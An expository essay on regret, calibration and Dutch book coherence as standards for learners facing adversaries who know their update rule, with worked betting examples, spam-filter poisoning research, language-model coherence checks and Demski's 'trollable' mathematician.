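# Regret bounds and calibration as norms for learners whose update rule an adversary knows

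## What a learner with a known update rule needs protection from

In statistics and the theory of rational belief, a learner is anything that revises its forecasts or choices as data come in, such as a person, a weather service or a trading program. Its update rule is the fixed procedure that turns past data into the next belief, forecast or action. Many results about learning assume that nobody picks the data with that rule in mind. A separate body of theory covers what a learner can still rely on when someone who knows the rule picks the data, the bets or the opposing moves.

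An attacker who knows a learner's update rule can mislead it even when every label is correct and the rule runs as designed. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, gives every word a score, roughly the probability that a message containing the word is spam, and computes the scores from labelled mail. Anyone can read the code, and spammers write some of the mail. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) assumed an attacker who knows the training algorithm and fills spam with words from ordinary correspondence. These messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, but they raise the spam scores of ordinary words, so the filter holds back legitimate mail. In earlier experiments, described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that access to 1% of the training messages was enough to make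 SpamBayes useless.

The assumption that failed was that later mail would come from the same distribution as the training mail. Barreno and colleagues point out that many learning methods assume this about their data. If it holds, a learner that makes few errors on the training data should make few on later data. An attacker who writes part of either can break that link. Two traditions offer standards that don't depend on this assumption. The Bayesian standard is coherence, which requires the learner's beliefs to fit together so that no bookmaker can guarantee it a loss. The other tradition requires performance guarantees that hold on every possible sequence of data, chiefly low regret and calibrated forecasts.

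### Credences, prices and the Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the usual link between credences and prices. If a bet pays a stake *S* when a claim is true and nothing otherwise, someone with credence *p* in the claim values the bet at *p* times *S*, and is equally happy to buy or sell it at that price.

Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker sells her a £1 bet on each claim, for £0.60 each.

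| Tomorrow | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +£0.40 | −£0.60 | −£0.20 |
| No rain | −£0.60 | +£0.40 | −£0.20 |

Ann has paid £1.20 for a pair of bets that returns exactly £1 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money however things turn out. She would also lose money with credences of 0.4 and 0.4, because the bookmaker would buy the pair from her for £0.80 and collect the £1. She is safe from this pair of bets only if her two credences add to 1.

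The general result is the Dutch Book theorem, which says that whenever a set of betting prices violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hájek also insists on the converse, that prices obeying the axioms admit no such set. Without it, everybody might be open to a sure loss, and Ann would gain nothing by making her credences obey the axioms. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who developed the argument, called credences "coherent" if they are safe from a Dutch book.

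A bookmaker needs little information to make a Dutch book. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* describes the usual picture, in which the bookmaker sees a spreadsheet of the agent's credences and knows nothing else about the world. If he also knew tomorrow's weather, he could win money from anyone, coherent or not, but his bets would not be a Dutch book, because they would lose if the weather turned out differently.

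A possible loss of this kind may not matter much to Ann, because she can decline to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that the same incoherent prices would give her a sure gain if someone took the other side of each bet. The argument also assumes that the value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of its parts. Hájek's counterexample is a traveller who needs two small prizes together to pay for a bus ticket. These objections seriously weaken the claim that incoherence costs money in ordinary life. They have less force where the agent has to post prices and an opponent who wants to win picks the bets, and the encyclopedia accepts that one should post coherent odds in such a setting. A spam filter is close to that position, because it must label every message and spammers write many of them.

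Ann's Dutch book is static. She places both bets at once, so her update rule plays no part. The rule matters when she bets both before and after learning something. For Bayesians the right rule is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in a claim to the old credence in it conditional on exactly what one has learned. One standard defence of this rule is a diachronic Dutch book, which spreads the bets over time in this way.

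### The game round by round

The other tradition starts from a repeated game, known as online learning because the learner has to act before all the data are in. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, and *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) describe essentially the same protocol. In each round:

1. The learner commits to a forecast or an action. If it randomizes, it commits to probabilities and then flips its coin.
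2. The adversary chooses the outcome, and with it the loss that each available action would bring, without seeing the coin flip.
3. The outcome becomes public, the learner suffers the loss of the action it took, and the update rule turns the longer record into the next commitment.

The difficulty of the game depends on who or what fills the second step. *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (2022) distinguishes three cases. In the stochastic case, each round's data come independently from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. An oblivious adversary may choose any sequence but must fix it before play begins. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's data based on the learner's past moves. The strongest adaptive adversary also knows the update rule, and the only thing it cannot know in advance is the learner's next coin flip.

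A method can work well in one of these settings and fail badly in another. Hartline notes that always picking the action with the best record so far is optimal when the data come from a fixed distribution, but that a simple alternating sequence defeats this rule completely. Every deterministic rule is vulnerable to an adversary who knows it. The adversary can compute the learner's next action, give that action a payoff of 0 and give every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing. But there must be some action that it picks in at most half of the rounds, and always playing that action would have earned at least half of the maximum payoff.

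The adversary in this argument can simulate a deterministic learner and write out a sequence that defeats it in advance, without watching the game. An oblivious adversary that knows the update rule is therefore as dangerous as an adaptive one. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) uses the same fact to show that a deterministic learner's guarantee against all sequences fixed in advance also holds against adaptive adversaries. The two kinds of adversary differ only when the learner randomizes, because an adversary can learn past coin flips only by watching.

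### Regret

Regret is the learner's cumulative loss minus the cumulative loss of the best member of a comparator class, the set of fixed actions, experts or policies that serve as its yardstick. Write $a_t$ for the learner's action in round $t$, $y_t$ for the outcome and $\ell$ for the loss. With fixed actions as the comparators, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(a_t,y_t)-\ell(a,y_t)\big].$$

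The maximum is reached at the fixed action with the smallest total loss, which is the best one in hindsight.

A learner is no-regret if $R_T/T$ tends to zero on every data sequence. Despite the name, total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Consider a weather forecaster whose rule is to predict for each day whatever happened the day before, starting with "dry". The loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. An adversary who knows the rule makes every forecast wrong.

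| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Loss | Loss of "always rain" | Loss of "always dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | rain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | rain | dry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | dry | rain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | rain | dry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | dry | rain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The best fixed forecast in hindsight is "always rain", with a loss of 2, so regret is 5 − 2 = 3, or 0.6 per day. If the adversary continues this way, average regret stays at about 0.5 per day in the long run instead of falling to zero.

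The "always rain" column records how that forecast would have done on these five outcomes. But an adversary that always contradicts the forecaster would have answered a steady forecast of rain with five dry days, and "always rain" would have lost 5 rather than 2. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) therefore limits the simple reading of regret, as how much less the learner would have lost by acting differently, to oblivious adversaries. Against an adaptive adversary, regret can still be calculated and can still be small, but it no longer measures how much better a different policy would have done.

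A second limit is that a regret bound only measures a learner against a chosen set of comparators. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) notes that predictions with low regret "are only as good as the baseline they are compared to". For the spam filter, Barreno and colleagues suggest running several classifiers as "experts" and combining their verdicts by a low-regret rule, which does almost as well as the best of them even if the attacker controls all the training data. If one attack fools every expert, the combined filter also fails, but its regret stays small. They propose designing a new expert whenever an attack gets through, which is sensible, but the regret guarantee plays no part in designing it.

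### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if, among the occasions on which the forecast was *p*, the event happened in a proportion close to *p*. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster announced a 30% chance. With $y_t=1$ for rain, $y_t=0$ for a dry day and $p_t$ for the forecast, Perdomo and Recht express perfect calibration as the condition that, for every value $p$,

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-p)=0.$$

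Forecasters rarely hit zero exactly, and the literature has several ways to measure the shortfall. A common one adds up the absolute value of this sum over all the announced values and divides by the number of rounds:

$$K_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-p)\Big|.$$

Here is a second forecaster on the same five days.

| Day | Forecast of rain | Outcome | $y_t-p_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
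| 1 | 0.5 | rain | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | dry | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | rain | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | dry | −0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | rain | +0.3 |

Outcome minus forecast sums to zero over the two days at 0.5, and to −0.1 over the three days at 0.7, because it rained on two of those three, slightly less than 70%. So $K_5$ is 0.1/5 = 0.02, which is very good. The forecaster who copied the previous day's weather in effect announced 0 on days 1, 3 and 5, when it rained, and 1 on days 2 and 4, when it did not. His sums are +3 and −2, so his $K_5$ is (3 + 2)/5 = 1, the worst score possible.

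The copier does very well by another measure. Perdomo and Recht derive his rule as a near-optimal way to make the average forecast match the average outcome. After $T$ rounds, the gap between the two is at most $1/T$, whatever the outcomes. Here he announced rain on two days out of five and it rained on three, so the gap was exactly 1/5. A deterministic rule that everybody knows can therefore guarantee a small gap against every adversary and still produce forecasts that are wrong every day. Calibration is also an incomplete measure, since a forecaster who said 0.6 on all five days would have had a perfect calibration score without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

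### What makes these norms of coherence

A coherence norm is a requirement on how beliefs or choices fit together, and its defenders support it by the harm that comes from violating it. Ann's case is a clear example. At her fixed prices, one set of bets loses her money whatever the weather, and she could discover the flaw by arithmetic before knowing whether it will rain.

A regret or calibration guarantee holds the update rule fixed and requires average regret, or calibration error, to go to zero on every data sequence. There are randomized learners that achieve each guarantee. If a rule lacks the guarantee, its regret or calibration error does not go to zero on some sequences, and someone who knows the rule may be able to construct one. Hartline calls no-regret a relaxed notion of rationality, a sort of lower bound, because a player who always made the best response would also satisfy it.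 It is less clear whether no-regret amounts to coherence, since Ann's two credences conflict with each other, whereas the copier's forecasts fail to meet a standard that someone else chose.

A forecaster can also meet one standard and fail another. If she gives rain a credence of 0.9 and no rain a credence of 0.1 on every day of a long drought, she is never open to a static Dutch book, but her calibration error is 0.9. Regret guarantees are weak in the short run. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound Hartline gives for one standard randomized algorithm is about 0.74 per round after five rounds, which rules out almost nothing, and about 0.017 after ten thousand.

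How much protection a learner gets from any of these standards therefore depends on what the adversary knows, what the adversary chooses, and whose loss the guarantee covers. A bookmaker needs to know only Ann's prices, the spammer knows the training algorithm and perhaps some of the training set, and the adaptive adversary knows everything except the next coin flip. The adversary may choose the bets, a fraction of the training mail, or the outcome of every round. Ann loses her own money to a Dutch book, whereas a regret bound covers the learner's total loss over all rounds, measured by the loss function the designer chose. A filter can keep that total low while one person never receives the one message that mattered to her. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated attacks on SpamBayes meant to block a specific message in this way.

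## A bookmaker who knows how the learner will update

Suppose Ann repairs her credences so that they obey the probability axioms both tonight and tomorrow. A bookmaker can no longer make a Dutch book against her on either day alone, but he may still be able to make one across the two days if he knows how she will update her credences.

Bayesians recommend conditionalization for that step. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, writes the new credence in a claim $H$, once an agent has learned exactly $E$, as

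$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\ \&\ E)}{P(E)},$$

provided that $P(E)$ was above zero. David Lewis proved that a bookmaker can make a diachronic Dutch book against anyone who updates differently. Paul Teller publicized the theorem in 1973, with full credit to Lewis, whose own treatment came out only in 1999.

### Three bets on a barometer

Let $E$ be the claim that the barometer falls overnight and $H$ the claim that it rains tomorrow. Ann's credence in $E$ is 0.5, and her credence in $H$ given $E$ is 0.8. But if the barometer does fall, she will distrust it and set her credence in $H$ to 0.6 instead of 0.8. The bookmaker knows this.

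1. Tonight he sells her a conditional bet on rain for £0.80. If the barometer falls, the bet pays £1 for rain and nothing for a dry day. If the barometer does not fall, he refunds the £0.80.
2. Also tonight, he sells her a side bet for £0.10 that pays £0.20 if the barometer falls.
3. If the barometer has fallen by morning, he buys the bet on rain back from her for £0.60, which is now her price.

Ann finds each of these prices fair when she accepts it. The conditional bet amounts to two ordinary bets, one paying £1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and one paying £0.80 if the barometer does not fall. Her credence that the barometer falls and it rains is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the first bet is worth £0.40 to her. Her credence that the barometer does not fall is 0.5, so the second is also worth £0.40.

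| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | −£0.80 + £0.60 = −£0.20 | −£0.80 + £0.80 = £0 |
| Side bet | −£0.10 + £0.20 = +£0.10 | −£0.10 |
| Ann's total | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

Tomorrow's weather makes no difference, because by then Ann no longer holds a bet on it.

The general case works in the same way. Let $q$ be the credence in $H$ to which she will move on learning $E$, and let $g=P(H\mid E)-q$ be the gap, for now a positive one. The bookmaker sells the conditional bet at $P(H\mid E)$, buys it back at $q$, and sells a side bet that pays $g$ if $E$ is true, for which she will give $P(E)\,g$. If $E$ is true, her total is

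$$-g+g-P(E)\,g=-P(E)\,g,$$

and if $E$ is false she loses the price of the side bet, which is also $P(E)\,g$. So the sure loss per £1 of stake is the probability of the evidence times the gap, here 0.5 × 0.2. A deviation that Ann will make only on very unlikely evidence costs her very little at these stakes, though the bookmaker can always propose larger ones.

### Why the bookmaker needs the rule in advance

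If Ann had been about to overreact to the barometer and move to 0.9, the same three bets would not have guaranteed the bookmaker a profit. If the barometer fell, she would have made £0.10 by selling back the bet on rain and another £0.10 on the side bet, finishing £0.20 up. If it did not fall, she would have finished £0.10 down. To exploit an overreaction, the bookmaker has to buy the conditional bet from her tonight at 0.80 and sell it back in the morning at 0.90. He must choose whether to buy or sell before the barometer moves, so he must already know which way she will err.

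The bookmaker doesn't need to know exactly how far her credence will move. If he knows only that it will end up at 0.7 or below, he can charge her £0.05 for a side bet that pays £0.10 if the barometer falls. She then loses £0.05 if the barometer stays up and at least £0.05 if it falls.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this dependence on advance knowledge to limit what the argument can prove. If an agent follows no rule and makes up her mind when the evidence is in, the bookmaker cannot work out his first bet. He therefore cannot book her this way, even if her new credence differs from her old conditional credence. On this view, the argument shows that if Ann settles on a rule, it should be conditionalization, but not that she should settle on one. This is a good defense for people, but it does not help a spam filter or any other learner that consists of a fixed procedure.

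Colin Howson raised a different objection to the diachronic argument. The blog post *U-Phil* quotes him from 1997 as saying that it is entirely rational to admit that one may later be induced to act irrationally, and that the argument absurdly condemns this admission as incoherent. For example, Ann might foresee that a persuasive neighbour will talk her out of trusting the barometer. Her credences tonight could all be sensible, including her credence about the neighbour's influence, and a bookmaker who knows about the neighbour could still offer her a series of bets that guarantees her a loss.

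In 1984 van Fraassen proved a similar diachronic Dutch book theorem for a principle called Reflection. Under Reflection, Ann's credence in rain, given that her credence tomorrow will be $r$, should be $r$ today. She would have to defer to tomorrow's opinions even if she expected to be drunk when she held them. Rescorla notes that many philosophers find Reflection implausible, and that some of them came to distrust all diachronic Dutch book arguments. Briggs and Mahtani instead looked for a principled difference between the arguments for Reflection and Lewis's argument that would rescue Lewis's.

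One possible reply to Howson is that the loss comes from tonight's credences and tomorrow's move together, so the fault can lie entirely in the move rather than in the admission. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know what Ann should believe tonight, but it is enough for a learner whose designer chose both its starting credences and its update rule.

A guaranteed loss of money may not reveal anything wrong with a belief as a belief. Rescorla separates the Dutch book theorems, which are settled mathematics, from the arguments philosophers build on them, and he reports growing scepticism about those arguments. If the opponent is really betting, though, the guaranteed loss is a serious enough defect in practice.

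### What conditionalizing protects against

Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that nobody can make a diachronic Dutch book against an agent who obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes. The bets Ann accepts tonight have an expected value of zero by her credences tonight. If the barometer falls, she will price tomorrow's bets by $P(\cdot\mid E)$, so their expected value given $E$ is also zero, and the same holds if the barometer does not fall. Averaging over the two cases gives the whole package an expected value of zero by tonight's credences. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so Ann's bets cannot guarantee a loss.

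Lewis and Skyrms both assumed that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a finite list and that she gives each proposition on the list a positive probability. Rescorla extends both theorems to evidence with a prior probability of zero, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity.

The proof uses Ann's own credences throughout, so it guarantees her safety only against a bookmaker who knows no more about the world than she does. One who already knows tomorrow's weather can still take her money. For a similar reason, two agents who both conditionalize perfectly can jointly lose money. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani 2022) discusses a result by Chen and colleagues in which several agents share a prior, learn different things and so come to hold different credences. If Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.5, the bookmaker buys a bet that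 pays £1 if it rains from Bob for £0.50, sells the same bet to Ann for £0.80 and makes £0.30 whatever the weather.

Lewis's bookmaker also does not choose the evidence. Ann will see the barometer whether or not it falls, rather than hearing about it only when it suits someone to tell her.

Finally, the theorem does not limit how much a coherent agent can lose through a bad prior. If the forecaster who expected rain with credence 0.9 on every day of a long drought regards the days as independent, conditionalizing on a dry day leaves her forecast for the next day unchanged. Anyone can sell her a £1 bet on rain for £0.90 each morning, and after a hundred dry days she will have lost £90. This is not a Dutch book, because she would have made money if it had rained every day.

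A second forecaster starts out thinking that every long-run frequency of rain is equally likely. After $n$ dry days in a row, conditionalization gives her a credence of $1/(n+2)$ in rain, and she loses about £4.20 over the same hundred days. Her losses also grow without limit as the drought continues, but extremely slowly. Both forecasters are coherent, and neither theorem gives a reason to prefer the second.

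### Learners with the wrong model

Economists call a learner misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true of the process that produces its data. In a paper revised in February 2026, Catonini and Lanzani asked whether a bookmaker can exploit a misspecified learner that otherwise follows Bayes's rule.

Catonini and Lanzani model an agent who bets on the state of the world and receives evidence whose probability depends on that state. The bookmaker can offer one bet on the state after each possible piece of evidence, but no bets on the evidence itself. They distinguish two kinds of Dutch book. In a deterministic Dutch book, the agent never gains, whatever the state and the evidence, and in some cases she loses. In the weaker kind, her expected payoff is not positive in any state and is negative in at least one, where the expectation in each state uses the true probabilities of the evidence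 in that state.

An agent escapes the deterministic kind if and only if she updates by Bayes's rule with some set of likelihoods, whether or not they are correct. (A likelihood is the probability of a piece of evidence given a state.) Equivalently, her present credences must be a weighted average of the credences she may move to. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.5, and she will move to 0.6 if the barometer falls and 0.55 if it doesn't. Her credence will rise either way, so the bookmaker can buy from her tonight, for £0.50, a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and sell it back tomorrow for at least £0.55, making a certain profit.

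This would fail if she were going to move to 0.6 or 0.2 instead, because 0.5 lies between them. Lewis's bookmaker could still have guaranteed her a loss for going to 0.6 when her conditional credence was 0.8, but he needed the side bet on the barometer. One kind of wrong model does expose an agent to a sure loss, namely one that still gives positive credence to a state the evidence has ruled out.

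Avoiding an expected loss is much harder. Catonini and Lanzani prove that an agent avoids it if and only if she derives all her credences from a single prior by Bayes's rule with the correct likelihoods. The prior may be lexicographic, meaning an ordered list of priors. She uses the next prior on the list when the evidence had probability zero under all the earlier ones.

Their variation on the Monty Hall problem shows what goes wrong otherwise. A car is behind one of three doors. The host secretly draws a door at random, works backwards from it through the repeating order A, B, C, and opens the first other door that does not hide the car. The player sees only which door is open and thinks the car is equally likely to be behind either of the other two. The bookmaker offers her a bet that wins £3 if the car is behind one of them and loses £2 if it is behind the other. She accepts because she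 expects to gain £0.50.

| Car behind | Less likely opening | More likely opening | Player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | door B (1/3): +£3 | door C (2/3): −£2 | −£0.33 |
| B | door C (1/3): +£3 | door A (2/3): −£2 | −£0.33 |
| C | door A (1/3): +£3 | door B (2/3): −£2 | −£0.33 |

Wherever the car is, she loses a third of a pound on average. The host opens door A twice as often when the car is behind B as when it is behind C, so her even odds between B and C after door A opens make sense only if she first thought C twice as likely as B. Likewise, her even odds after door B opens require A to have been twice as likely as C, and her even odds after door C opens require B to have been twice as likely as A, but no prior satisfies all three conditions.

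An agent with the correct likelihoods cannot be made to lose in every state. When each piece of evidence is weighted by how often it really occurs under her prior, the bets she accepts have a positive total expected payoff, so she comes out ahead in at least one state. A misspecified agent gives the evidence the wrong weights, so this sum no longer guarantees that she comes out ahead in any state.

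The result is less alarming for a single player than it sounds, because she sees only one open door and may well win £3. The loss is certain only in aggregate, across many players or for one who plays many times without learning. Catonini and Lanzani argue that the error can last that long. In another of their examples, a start-up treats its milestones as independent when each success makes the next more likely. A good firm's long-run success rate is exactly what its wrong model predicts, and its beliefs about its own quality converge to the truth, so it sees no reason in the data to change the model. A venture capitalist buys firms with mixed records slightly too cheaply and lends to firms with four straight successes on terms that are very expensive for the bad ones. On average, he profits from both good and bad firms.

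This bookmaker needs to know more than Lewis's did, because he has to understand how the evidence arises, though he can be somewhat wrong about it. In the Monty Hall game, the £3 and £2 bets still work as long as the host opens the likelier door more than one and a half times as often as the other. More generally, Catonini and Lanzani show that the bookmaker's error must be small relative to his disagreement with the agent. Some may object that no bookmaker knows an agent's beliefs, but they answer that he can find bets she will accept by trial and error. That seems right if he can approach the same learner repeatedly, but rather optimistic if he meets her only once.

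The term "coherence" also fits this second requirement poorly. Ann could find the flaw in her two prices for rain by arithmetic alone. The Monty Hall player's probabilities are coherent each time she looks, and she has to know how the host really chooses doors to discover that they don't fit together from one time to the next.

### Betting against forecasts as they change

Weather forecasters rarely fit Lewis's picture. Overnight they learn whether it rained, but they also receive readings from stations all over the world, and nobody could list in advance everything that might arrive. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) makes this his main case against the standard that forecasts should change by conditionalizing on the observed outcomes. If Ann's credence in rain goes from 0.8 to 0.6, an onlooker cannot tell whether she broke the rule or learned something else that made rain less likely.

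Vovk proves that for any sequence of outcomes, and any sequence of forecasts that give every possible future a positive probability, there is a larger probability model, with extra hidden information, in which conditionalization would have produced exactly those forecasts. An opponent who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes therefore cannot win money from the forecaster without risking a loss. This holds whether or not the forecaster follows an update rule, which gives van Fraassen's reply some mathematical support.

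Vovk drops the demand for a riskless gain. In his protocol, an opponent called Sceptic starts with one unit of capital and may never go into debt. Each day Sceptic buys or sells bets on the future at the forecaster's prices, and the next day he can trade them again at the new prices. If his capital becomes very large, the forecasts have failed a test that Vovk calls agreement with reality, of which calibration is one aspect.

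Suppose the forecaster's conditional credence in rain given a falling barometer is always 0.8, but he always moves to 0.6 when the barometer falls. Each time, Sceptic sells a conditional bet at 0.80, with a stake equal to his whole capital, and buys it back at 0.60, gaining 20%. If the forecaster moved almost to 1 instead, Sceptic would lose no more than 20%. Sceptic's gain after one falling barometer is not significant, but after 26 his capital has grown more than a hundredfold. If the forecasts were sound, the probability of a hundredfold gain would be at most 1%.

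Sceptic can look for this pattern without knowing the update rule, but he risks his capital while he looks. An opponent who already knows the rule can bet on the right side immediately.

Vovk also shows what a decision maker gains from forecasts that survive such a test. Let her losses lie between 0 and 1 in each of $N$ rounds, let each loss depend on outcomes up to $K$ steps ahead, and let her always choose the action with the smallest expected loss according to the forecasts. Then either her total loss exceeds that of any rival strategy by less than

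$$2\sqrt{KN\ln(1/\varepsilon)},$$

or a suitable betting strategy multiplies Sceptic's capital by at least $1/\varepsilon$. For one-step forecasts over 10,000 rounds, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the excess is below 430, or about 0.043 per round. This looks much like a regret bound, except that it allows for the possibility that the forecasts are bad. Vovk adds that its interpretation depends on the forecasts and outcomes not reacting to her decisions.

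### Checking language models for coherence

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, will state a probability for almost anything, and a tester can ask about thousands of related events at little cost. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to use this for checks that need no labels, meaning that nobody has to find out which events really happened. In the August 2026 version of the proposal, a tester makes up a set of events whose logical relations are known, asks the model for its probabilities $p(E_i)$, and computes the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee himself per unit of total stake:

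$$L(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $E_i$, negative if the bettor sells the bet, $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For Ann's original credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the bettor sells half a unit of each bet and $L$ is 0.10. $L$ is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, so developers could report it as a score or add it to training as a penalty. Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistent choices between bundles of goods and between risky portfolios.

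The number is informative because the total stake is capped. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books in the probabilities that language-model agents give, and it treats a Dutch book as either present or absent, because without a cap a bookmaker can scale up any sure profit as far as he likes. It tests whether a model gives the same event the same probability under different descriptions, whether the model ever gives a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that contains it, and whether its probabilities add up as they should.

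Andrews notes that a model can pass all such checks with beliefs and goals that are arbitrary or even terrible. The checks also don't measure calibration, which requires real outcomes. A model can be coherent but badly calibrated, or well calibrated on many events but incoherent. Andrews does cite some evidence that coherence and accuracy go together in practice. In work by Paleka and colleagues (2025), the consistency of a model's forecasts predicted their accuracy.

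Forcing a model's probabilities to be coherent can make them more or less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's raw probabilities for 412 propositions to make them coherent, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% where the adjustment reconciled a claim with its negation. It fell from 50.0% to 46.8% where the adjustment made two paraphrases of a claim agree, because the compromise moved estimates that were already close to guesses further from the truth. This is one experiment in a single preprint, but the mechanism is plausible, since two paraphrases can agree on a wrong answer.

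The probability check also tests coherence only at one time. A model could give coherent probabilities both before and after reading a document, and score zero both times, yet lower its probability for a claim from 0.8 to 0.6 when its earlier conditional probability for that claim, given the document, was 0.8. To catch this, a tester would have to ask for the conditional probabilities beforehand and make sure the model learned nothing but the document in between.

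## A mathematician shown proofs chosen by someone else

Lewis's bookmaker could not choose what Ann learned. Suppose she is now a mathematician who learns from proofs, and someone else decides which proofs she sees and in what order. Even if every proof is correct, he can push her credence in an unproved claim close to 0, then close to 1, and back again, provided he knows her credences and how she updates them.

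### Credences about unproved sentences

Mathematicians often have some confidence in claims that nobody has proved. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, although the bound does not prove the conjecture. They also mention the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Ann knows how to compute this digit but has not done so, and a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 seems sensible.

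Strictly speaking, the probability axioms forbid this. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, so every claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Ann should therefore be as sure that the digit is 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can also make a Dutch book against her. For £0.10, he buys from her a bet that pays £1 if the digit is 7, and he cannot lose because the digit could not have been anything else. To be safe from him, Ann would have to be logically omniscient, which means knowing every consequence of what she knows.

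No computer program can compute fully coherent credences for the sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such credences would give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, meaning one whose negation is a theorem. A program that computed them could answer every question put to it, with "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, and no program can do that. So a computable reasoner has to settle for propositional coherence, which means obeying the probability axioms as far as "and", "or", "not" and "if" are concerned. She is certain of "X or not X", but she may give 0.4 to a theorem whose proof she has not seen.

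### Moving a credence with true theorems

Abram Demski calls a mathematician "trollable" if someone can move her credences up and down as he likes by choosing which truths to show her. He assumes that her credences are computable and propositionally coherent, that she gives no theorem a probability of zero, and that she conditionalizes on each theorem she is shown. The simplest version of the proof, which is mostly Scott Garrabrant's, starts with any sentence X to which she gives a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

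1. The troll looks for a theorem T with $P(T\mid X)\le\tfrac12$. There must be one. If every theorem had a conditional credence above one half, every refutable sentence would have one below one half, and a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by checking her credences.
2. He shows her a proof of "X implies T". This is a theorem because anything implies a theorem. He keeps the proof of T to himself.
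3. She conditionalizes. The new theorem rules out only the case in which X is true and T is false, so it takes probability away from X and none from its negation. Her new odds on X are

$$\frac{P(X\mid X\to T)}{P(\neg X\mid X\to T)}=\frac{P(X\ \&\ T)}{P(\neg X)}=P(T\mid X)\,\frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)},$$

which is at most half of what they were.

4. Her new credences are still computable, propositionally coherent and above zero for every theorem, so he can look for another T. To raise her credence in X, he does the same to "not X".

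Suppose Ann gives X a credence of 0.5 and T a credence of 0.4, and regards them as independent.

| | At first | Shown "X implies T" | Shown "not X implies T" | Shown T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and T | 0.2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| X and not T | 0.3 | 0 | 3/7 | 0 |
| not X and T | 0.2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| not X and not T | 0.3 | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence in X** | **0.5** | **2/7 (0.29)** | **5/7 (0.71)** | **0.5** |

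A proof of T would not have changed her credence in X. The troll instead shows her a proof of something weaker than T, choosing "X implies T" to lower her credence or "not-X implies T" to raise it. Each theorem uses a new T, to which she gives probability 0.4 conditional on the theorem's antecedent and everything shown so far. Five theorems of the first kind lower her credence in X to about 1%, and ten of the second kind then raise it to about 99%.

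It is hard to say what she did wrong at any single step. Demski compares her case to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Many people would reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute X, no proof ever settles X. As long as the mathematician's credence in X never reaches exactly 0 or 1, the troll can keep shifting it forever, so it never converges. If X is provable, she may eventually see a proof, but until then the troll can make her credence as wrong as he likes.

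Demski's own version covers a mathematician who updates on the fact that a theorem is provable, rather than on the theorem. The troll attacks the claim that X is irrefutable. He picks a theorem Y that she thinks is at most 50% likely to be irrefutable if X is, and shows her that "X implies Y" is provable. If X is irrefutable, Y must be too, since a refutation of Y would give one of X. Her odds that X is irrefutable therefore fall by at least half. She believes that whatever is provable is true, so she can never give X more credence than she gives the claim that X is irrefutable. By repeating this, the troll can force her credence in X as low as he wants.

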